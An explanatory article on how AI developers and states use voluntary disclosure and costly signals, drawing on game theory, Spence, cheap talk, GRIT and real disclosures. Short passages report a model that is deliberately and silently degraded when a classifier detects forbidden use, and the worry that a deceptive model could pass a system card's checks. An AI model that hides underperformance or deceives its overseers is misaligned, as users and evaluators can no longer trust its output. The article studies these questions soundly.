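# Unilateral transparency and costly signaling by AI developers and states

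## What developers and states publish, and what is disputed about it

Unilateral disclosure means that a developer or government publishes information about its own artificial intelligence (AI) work even though no law requires it and no one else has promised to do the same. Companies that build the most capable models publish the tests they run, the policies they intend to follow and, more rarely, figures on how they train the models. A government does much the same when it publishes its rules for military use of AI without being bound by a treaty to do so. People disagree about what unilateral disclosure achieves, especially how it affects competitors.

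On 22 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released figures that AI developers usually guard. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining loss of thirteen of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki acknowledged that such information is useful to competitors, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures mattered more.

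Twelve days after OpenAI released its loss curve, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding in kind. Opinions divide on whether seeing OpenAI's curve will lead Anthropic or anyone else to train more slowly or more carefully.

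### Four kinds of disclosure

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, a framework usually names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. It also sets out when the developer will test for these capabilities and how the results will affect its decisions to develop or deploy a model. Some developers add dated goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company committed in February 2026 to building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of all the outsiders Anthropic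 pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026. Anyone can check that the goal existed and that the company met its date, because the old wording is still on the page, but the company itself made the comparison between its method and the outsiders' efforts.

Evaluation results appear mostly in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish along with a model. The card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) anyone can download, describes a test of what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI retrained the larger version to be dangerous in biology and chemistry and in hacking, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even then the model did not reach the "High" level in the company's framework. Outsiders with enough hardware can attempt the same experiment, though without OpenAI's training tools.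 They can test less when a company offers a model only over the internet, and they cannot test it at all when the company keeps it to itself.

That last case matters more as companies publish assessments of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues at length, in numbered claims, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody gave them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but still noted that Anthropic's case rested substantially on evidence the public cannot see. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but does not let them examine the evidence themselves.

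Figures on computing power and training are the hardest to verify. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, but no outsider can count the operations. OpenAI measured its loss figures on text from its own private codebase, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Comparisons between companies are also shaky because, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores vary with the test data and with how each model splits text into pieces.

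A company could cheat under a rule that capped progress on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite and it would count as extremely weak under the rule. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot, so outsiders must rely on the company's good faith or send in auditors who can read its training code and data.

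A *model specification* describes how a developer wants its model to behave, including whose instructions it should follow, what it should refuse, and how it should treat users. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The public is better placed to check this kind of document, because anyone with access to the model can repeatedly compare its behavior with the text. But they cannot see how the company used the text in training, or whether it applies the same specification to the models it runs internally.

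### The White House commitments of 2023

Much of the present practice goes back to a set of promises that the Biden administration obtained from American companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight:

1. to test models for dangers before major releases, using outside experts as well as staff;
2. to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
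3. to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to give users a way of telling whether sound or pictures come from an AI system, for example by watermarks;
6. to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of significant new models;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
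8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these promises on 21 July 2023, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more companies that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

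The promises were narrower than they appear in the list. In the July text, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Only the sixth promise was specifically about publication, and it let companies leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

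Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House commitments had no penalties and no mechanism to monitor what companies did. On the day of the first signing, O'Brien and Miller (2023) observed in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would do the auditing. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same ground. Using public evidence up to the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen signatories an average score of 52%. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, several people nonetheless called the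 promises a good first step because they let policy makers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

### Two games

Whether a promise or a published figure can change what a competitor does depends on what the competitor stands to gain. Game theorists have two standard models for this, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same kind of analysis to AI companies. Suppose companies A and B each choose between holding back, which means keeping safety work at an acceptable level even though this slows the company down, and racing, which means letting that level drop. Companies that hold back still compete. In the tables below, the numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

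In the *prisoner's dilemma* the best outcome for each company is to race while the other holds back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore one point better for A whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

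In the *assurance game*, or stag hunt (two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone), the 3s and 4s are swapped.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does and to race if B races. Mutual restraint is stable once both expect it, but unfortunately so is mutual racing.

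A's expectations about B therefore matter in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game, A can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If B publishes something that raises A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected payoff from racing rises from 1.8 to 2.2 and the payoff from holding back rises from 1.6 to 2.4, so A switches from racing to holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 3*p* + 1 from racing and 3*p* from holding back, so racing is better even if A is certain that B will hold back.

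Mutual restraint is not guaranteed in the assurance game either. If A loses two points, rather than scoring zero, when it holds back and B does not, A needs to be more than 75% confident that B will hold back before it does so itself.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which payoff table fits AI development. The answer depends heavily on how much a company gains by being first. If latecomers can catch up easily, a company gains less by racing while others hold back, and the assurance game becomes the better description. Repeated interaction has a similar effect, because a company that expects to face the same rival again risks retaliation and the loss of future cooperation.

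### What the two views predict

On the *reciprocity view*, one side's disclosure leads rivals to disclose or show restraint in turn, which moves them towards agreement. Companies cannot see how careful their competitors are, and some race only because they suspect the others of racing. Askell and colleagues argue that a company's openness about its intentions and actions can lead others to trust it more, and that both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves. Pachocki hoped that OpenAI's figures would be a step towards a shared basis for slowing down together. If this view is right, rivals should respond to a costly disclosure with costly disclosures of their own, and in time some should accept delays or limits that they would otherwise have refused. They should also become less open again if the first company does.

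The *reputation view* holds that disclosure mainly wins favour with customers, staff, investors and regulators, and does not change what rivals gain by racing. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC told Transformer that the companies had the trappings of responsible development but not much of the follow-through. The view is compatible with sincere disclosure, since even an honest disclosure may give a competitor no reason to slow down. It predicts that rivals will copy whatever kinds of disclosure impress customers, staff, investors and regulators, in as little detail as those audiences will accept, and keep to their own timetables for training and release.

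Both views predict imitation, so imitation is weak evidence for either. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki fits the reciprocity view well, but Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to follow suit four days earlier, and a company concerned about its reputation might have done the same. A rival accepting a limit or a delay because of what it had read would be much better evidence for reciprocity.

Reputation can also partly replace the trust that the reciprocity view relies on. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that customers and regulators can tell which companies race and penalize them by more than one point. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so disclosure helps without either company coming to trust the other.

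### Showing and holding back

Companies tend to announce disclosure and restraint in the same essays, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's loss figures were disclosure, and although Pachocki proposed common limits alongside them, publishing the figures did not itself delay any model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* recounts Pachocki writing in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Such slowdowns are restraint, and Anthropic gave an example on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier,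 Part 2*, an essay that presents the company's voluntary actions alongside proposals for legislation.

Disclosure changes what a rival believes, while restraint also changes the rival's situation, for instance by leaving customers for it to win. Either can signal how careful a company is, and the signal is more informative if a careless company would not find it worthwhile to do the same. Restraint signals nothing if nobody hears about it, so a company that wants credit for restraint has to disclose it.

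Readers may interpret a developer's disclosures in more than one way. Anthropic's charts of 4 December include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released, and 机器之心 singled out the November model as markedly more capable than the best one Anthropic sells. A competitor could take this as proof that Anthropic keeps powerful models off the market, or could equally conclude that Anthropic is further ahead than expected and that it must speed up its own work to catch up.

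## What makes a disclosure a credible signal

A competitor who studies Anthropic's charts would like to know whether the company would slow down if its models became dangerous, but the charts don't show this. Economists call a hidden trait like this the sender's *type*, and an action from which others infer it a *signal*. Suppose, for simplicity, that every developer is either careful or careless. Careless developers also benefit when others think they are careful, so a disclosure is good evidence of care only if a careless developer would probably not have made it.

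### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how a signal can be credible. It models an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer, and more productive workers are worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this model teaches them nothing useful for the job. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* in money and effort, and a more productive worker half that.

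Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 2 − *r* by studying and 1 by not studying, and so doesn't study if *r* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *r*/2 by studying, and so studies if *r* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study. The employer keeps finding that educated workers are more productive, even though education didn't raise their productivity.

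Economists call this outcome *separating* because different types act differently, which makes the signal informative. When all types act alike, the outcome is *pooling*, and the signal doesn't help distinguish them. Education separates the workers because it costs one group more than the other. Spence pointed out that if it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer could not tell them apart however high the cost was.

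Likewise, a disclosure distinguishes careful AI developers from careless ones if careful developers would gain more from a reputation for care than the disclosure costs them, and careless developers would gain less than it costs them.

### Careful and careless developers

Suppose that a reputation for care is worth 5 points to any developer, in contracts, goodwill from regulators and patience from rivals, and that half of all developers are careful. Readers who are unsure about a developer give it credit in proportion to how likely they think it is to be careful, so a developer they think is 50% likely to be careful gets 2.5 points.

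Publishing a framework document takes 1 point from either type of developer. If readers assume that a developer without one is careless, staying silent earns 0 and publishing earns 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so both types publish. Readers still think each developer is 50% likely to be careful, and every developer is a point worse off than if nobody published frameworks or expected them. Spence described the same problem in hiring, where employers can keep requiring a qualification even though it gives them no information about applicants.

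Admitting outside evaluators lowers a careful developer's payoff by 3 points, through staff time and lost secrecy. It lowers a careless developer's payoff by 9 points, because that company must also repair, or work hard to hide, any problems the evaluators would find.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone publishes a framework** | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
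| **Admits evaluators, and readers believe it is careful** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| **The same, if a reputation for care is worth 12 to the careless** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 12 − 9 = 3 |

If a reputation for care is worth 5 points to every developer, only careful developers admit evaluators, so observers can safely infer that a developer who admits them is careful. But the reputation might be worth more to a careless developer, for example because a reassured rival would wait while the careless developer took the lead. If it is worth 12 points to the careless developer, that developer gains 3 points by admitting evaluators too, and observers can no longer tell the two types apart by whether they admit evaluators.

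The signal loses value gradually as careless developers start to imitate careful ones and readers trust it less. Careless developers no longer gain by imitating once readers think a developer with evaluators is only 75% likely to be careful (0.75 × 12 = 9). With equal numbers of careful and careless developers, that happens when one careless developer in three has let evaluators in.

Readers could also ask for evaluators to get more access. Suppose both developers' costs rise in proportion to access. With one and a half times the original access, disclosure would cost the careful developer 4.5 for a reputation worth 5 to it, and the careless developer 13.5 for one worth 12, so disclosure would again separate the two. If the reputation were worth more than 15 to the careless developer, no level of access would work, because any level that deterred it would cost the careful developer more than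 5. The available levels of access also matter. If evaluators can have only the original access or double, the original fails to deter some careless developers, and double costs the careful developer 6, which is more than it gains. Spence made the same point about education that comes only in lumps of one or three units.

Two features of Spence's hiring model fit AI poorly. First, employers in the model eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct their mistaken beliefs. Readers of a developer's disclosures may wait years for comparable evidence, since a careless company can be lucky for a long time. Second, the model assumes that each applicant is in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. Developers publish repeatedly, which gives them a reason to be accurate even when a particular document costs them little.

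Spence noted that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. The same reasoning applies to companies that say openness is good business, because a careless developer would also make a disclosure that pays for itself in sales or recruits.

### When talk is cheap

*Cheap talk* is a statement the speaker can make without any loss, whether it is true or false. A company's promise to hold back is cheap talk if nobody will check it or punish the company for breaking it. In both of the games set out earlier, company B does better if A holds back, whatever B intends to do. If B plans to race, it gets 4 points instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 instead of 1 in the assurance game. So B would announce restraint whether or not it planned to hold back, and A learns nothing from the announcement.

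Talk can still inform when the two sides want roughly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows a quantity that a receiver has to guess before acting. In their model, the sender effectively reports only which of several ranges the quantity lies in, and the report is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose a developer knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants precautions that match the risk, while the developer wants them 10 points lighter. Each side dislikes precautions that are too strict as much as ones that are too light by the same amount. The regulator cannot trust an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. It can trust a coarser report, in which the developer says "low" if the risk is below 70 and "high" if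 it is above. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either option, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 70 and "high" when it is above.

The developer is telling the truth in this example, but "low" covers most of the scale. If the developer wanted precautions only 5 points lighter than the regulator did, it could credibly report three grades of risk. If it wanted them 25 or more points lighter, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, while talk is useless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

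All of this assumes that the receiver cannot check the sender's claims. Economists also study the opposite case, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats that case and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and AI disclosures fall at different points along it. Cost matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, while a test they can repeat is near the verifiable end and can persuade a skeptic even if it cost the developer almost nothing to publish.

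### Four ways to pay for a signal

Much of the theory of costly signals between states concerns threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the difference between signaling and commitment. A sunk cost reveals what the sender was already like, whereas tied hands also give the sender a new reason to do as it said.

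In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who keeps a commitment avoids the penalty for breaking it, while sunk costs are lost whether or not the leader follows through. Leaders in the model also never bluff, and Fearon acknowledged the puzzle of why real leaders sometimes do. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they make public promises. A developer can avoid the penalty by keeping its promise, but the promise can bind it to a course that later turns out to be unwise.

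Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these two features independently gives four types.

| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays at the start** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
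| **Sender pays afterwards** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Installment costs* are fixed costs that fall in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek observes that when a sender can stop paying installments, it may also need to tie its hands to be believed. A sender pays *reducible costs* at the start and recovers them if it does what it said. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. This was disruptive, but it made a war less costly for the United States and so made the threat of one more credible. Similarly, a developer could pay early for safety research that it will need if it keeps a promise to slow down but will largely waste if it races.

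Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults, each of whom read about a country threatening war over territory. Quek told them that the threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more convincing than one with no cost, but a threat with a cost of 10 was. Reducible costs made the threat more convincing even at 2.

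The country ended up with the same payoffs under reducible costs as under tied hands. With tied hands, it would lose 2 only if it failed to carry out the threat. With reducible costs, it had already lost 2 and would get 2 back by carrying out the threat. Yet respondents seem to have been more impressed by the upfront loss than by the future penalty. If rivals and regulators think the same way, a modest investment made now may reassure them more than an equally large penalty for breaking a promise. The experiment is weak evidence that they do, because participants were judging an imaginary threat and had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment by Quek, where people played the game themselves, those on the receiving end were just as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

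### Where AI disclosures fit

Like the nuclear base, most AI disclosures combine several kinds of cost.

*Safety frameworks* mainly tie hands, and usually only weakly. Drafting one costs a careless company no more than a careful one. A promise to stop when a model reaches some dangerous capability costs nothing until a model reaches it, and after that the penalty for breaking the promise depends on outsiders noticing and caring. It is easier to hold a company to dated goals, but a developer can rewrite its own framework. When Anthropic amended its core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Such criticism is the penalty meant to keep a company to its word, and in this case it was not enough to deter the change. The tests a framework requires are an installment cost, which the company has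 to pay with each new model.

*Evaluation results* involve sunk costs, since the developer has paid for the tests before it publishes the system card. Publishing the results can still distinguish developers because a company with bad results loses more by doing so, provided that it cannot omit or misreport them. This condition is safest to assume when outsiders can attempt the tests themselves, as with gpt-oss.

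A signal can reveal at most what the sender knows, so even an honest and expensive system card can miss dangers in a model. After reading the system card for Claude 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested that a company would publish much the same card if it released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that it had done enough checks. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 Opus was such a model, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card. Making the card more expensive to publish would not solve this problem, because a careful developer may still be mistaken about its own model.

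*Figures on computing power and training* are the clearest example of a sunk cost. Once OpenAI had published its loss curve, competitors could use it whatever OpenAI did next. But publishing such figures probably costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one. Spence noted that education might signal ability for some jobs and not for others, depending on which abilities lower the cost of acquiring it. Similarly, the cost of publishing a loss curve probably depends on how far ahead a company is and how much rivals could learn from the figures, neither of which has much to do with how careful the company is. Publishing the figures may show that a company is willing to give something up, but it might do that to impress regulators or to show off its lead.

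*Model specifications* tie a developer's hands more tightly than most frameworks do, because any user can publish a conversation in which the model breaks its developer's stated rules. The developer suffers for publishing a specification only if the model later violates it. But users can only expose violations they can recognize. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives an example from June 2026. According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable, the model's performance would silently get worse if a separate classifier detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models, which the terms of service forbid. Users could not have reliably distinguished this deliberate degradation from an ordinary bad answer, and they knew about it because Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought concludes that companies should guarantee how a model behaves in use, as well as publish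 what they trained it to do.

Hosting outside evaluators for months is an installment cost, and it also ties the company's hands if sending them home early would cause an outcry. Between states, sunk costs may not work as signals at all if one side expects AI to make it dominant, because that side would then accept almost any expense to keep the other calm.

### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It counted unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of installment costs included continued verification of AI systems and tools for tracking the chips in data centers. For reducible costs, it suggested investment in more interpretable models.

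Some of the labels are debatable. CSET counted licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, although a license that a company must keep renewing is an installment cost. CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a cost if it fails to keep its word. This definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word.

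One of CSET's three case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a detailed system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. CSET judged that the card was a weaker signal of commitment to safety than it might have been, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. CSET wrote, in a passage The Decoder quotes, that Anthropic had shown "its willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

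This reading is plausible, but it depends on facts that outsiders could not easily check. A developer whose chatbot was unreliable, or that had too few chips to serve customers, would have lost little revenue by announcing the same delay. Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time, so the signal grew stronger only as the delay continued.

The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a later case in which Anthropic provided more evidence. On 7 April 2026, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because of its hacking abilities. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defenses first. The card made it easier to believe that Anthropic had something valuable to hold back. But it also advertised the model, so a careless company might have been glad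 to publish it too.

CSET cautioned that signals can be noisy, and that people may read a message into actions that nobody meant as signals, as competitors did with ChatGPT's release. Signals can also cost more than the sender intended. CSET warned that the American government, by presenting its AI policy as democratic, may alienate partners who do not share democratic values and expose itself to charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. A foreign rival could therefore dismiss a sacrifice that looks large at home.

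The comparison soon caused trouble at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, a co-author of the paper, sat on the board. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner in an email and said the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner said matters came to a head with the paper, after years in which the directors who dismissed Altman had come to feel that they could not believe what he told them.

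The paper was research on how governments and companies can make their intentions clear, but Altman was reportedly worried about how a regulator would read it. His concern fits the reputation view, but it is not evidence about whether Anthropic's delay made OpenAI or anyone else more willing to slow down.

### How a signal wears out

A disclosure that once set careful developers apart may stop doing so. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses ideas from evolutionary biology to explain why. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can convey that their technology and the way they develop it are good for society, including actions they did not intend as messages.

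Signals vary in how easy they are to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a weak gazelle cannot leap as high. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colors and gain some of the protection, which gives predators less reason to heed the warning. Rosenstock argues that being hard to fake and being costly serve the same purpose, because either can make imitation unattractive.

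Suppose that ten of twenty developers are careful, and that at first only those ten publish safety principles, before anyone rewards them for it. A reader can then be sure that a developer with published principles is careful. Once customers start to favor developers with principles, five careless developers publish them too, and the probability that a developer with principles is careful drops to two in three. When all twenty have published, it is one in two, the same as before anyone did. At that point, only the absence of principles would be informative, because a developer without them would stand out.

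Rosenstock relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. British colonial officials in India are said to have offered a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. The risk in AI is that a company will produce whatever document or test score earns credit without doing the work it used to indicate. This can happen without anyone lying. Rosenstock points out that the employees who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, yet the principles may still be no useful guide to what the company will do if its incentives conflict with them.

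Outright deception tends to stop working because people stop believing claims that are often badly wrong. Small departures from the truth last longer, especially when the terms are as vague as "rigorous testing" or "appropriate safeguards", because people are less likely to notice them. A company can also mislead without saying anything false, by reporting a measure on which its product does well and leaving out related ones on which it does badly. AI developers can do this more easily than most companies because they know so much more about their products than anyone else does.

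Rosenstock suggests that regulators and other readers look for signals that are hard to send without doing the underlying work, and avoid relying on any single metric, since a company will find it harder to game several kinds of evidence at once. They should also expect to reassess what a disclosure means as more companies adopt it. A developer that wants others to recognize it as careful may therefore have to keep finding new things to disclose that are increasingly hard to imitate.

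## How one side's openness could lead a rival to answer it

A rival can accept that a developer is careful and still carry on exactly as before. For one company's disclosure to lead to an agreement, as the reciprocity view expects, four things have to be true:

1. The rival notices the disclosure and understands it.
2. The disclosure makes the rival trust the company more.
3. Given that level of trust, the rival does better by answering with openness or restraint of its own than by taking advantage.
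4. Repeated exchanges settle into terms that each side can check.

Someone who is 80% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident that a disclosure will lead to an agreement.

### Being noticed and understood

Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI did, so large developers clearly notice what their competitors publish. It is harder for them to understand what a competitor means by it. Rosenstock illustrates this with a simple game. One player sees whether a coin lands heads or tails and sends one of two messages to another player, who guesses the result. If the players have no common language, either message could stand for heads. They will usually settle on a code by trial and error, but they could also both switch codes after every wrong guess and keep misunderstanding each other, even though both want to communicate. AI developers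 have less reason than these players to be clear, and they rarely find out how a competitor interpreted them. They also address several audiences at once, so the same delayed release may look like caution to a regulator and weakness to a competitor.

Misunderstandings do more damage when only one side knows about them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) presents models in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. A developer can correct a competitor who misreads its loss curve in a public post. But if the competitor's executives misread the curve in a closed meeting and speed up training, the developer sees only the faster training and may conclude that the competitor was never trustworthy.

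A developer can reduce this risk by explaining what a disclosure means and what response it hopes for. An insincere developer could say the same thing, so the developer also has to back up its explanation with action.

### Osgood's plan for a first move

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a plan of this kind for the United States and the Soviet Union in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Osgood described it as an arms race in reverse and named it GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's ground rules, and a psychology textbook from Macmillan adds the condition about retaliation. Together they give the following steps:

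1. *Announce.* One side says publicly, before it acts, that it is about to take a step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. *Act.* It takes a small conciliatory step. Over time the steps should vary in kind, from science and trade to arms, and the opponent should not be able to predict them before the announcement.
3. *Invite.* It explicitly asks the opponent to reciprocate in some form, without insisting on the same step.
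4. *Keep the capacity to defend.* It does not weaken its ability to retaliate.
5. *Repeat.* It continues for a considerable time even if the opponent does not respond, but takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.

An AI developer following GRIT might announce that it will publish a series of training figures, release the first set, and invite rivals to do something comparable. It would keep the computing power and research staff it needs to catch up if a rival used the figures to pull ahead. Later, more sensitive disclosures, such as its plans for the next training run, would depend on what rivals had published in the meantime.

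Psychologists tested GRIT by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. In the version run by Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played thirty rounds against one of four programmed strategies:

- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice, and some retaliation when the other side took advantage;
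- a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive;
- *tit for tat*, which copied the other side's previous move, without any communication;
- a control that cooperated half the time.

GRIT produced more cooperation than the other three programs, among both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference disappeared towards the end of those rounds.

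In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. Each then faced an opponent that cooperated half the time for ten rounds and switched to GRIT, tit for tat or constant cooperation for the next ten. Even the competitors became cooperative in response to GRIT, but neither group did in response to tit for tat or constant cooperation.

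In the 1978 experiment, GRIT included communication and tit for tat did not, so communication alone might have made the difference. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, separated the effects of strategy and communication by testing both strategies with and without communication. The 80 participants had six options in each round, and the instructions described the game as an arms race. GRIT still won more cooperation than tit for tat, and GRIT with communication won the most. But participants also took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player. Communication made participants less likely to deceive the GRIT player. Betz suggested that GRIT may need modifying to prevent exploitation.

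In these experiments a computer program went first and had nothing to lose, so they show how people respond to GRIT but not whether anyone would dare to start it. They also lasted thirty rounds with clear moves, whereas AI developers may exchange only a few ambiguous ones. Evidence from outside the laboratory is somewhat reassuring. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen 1987) reviewed both experiments and studies of relations between countries, and found in both that general reciprocity usually wins an adversary's cooperation when one side also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition.

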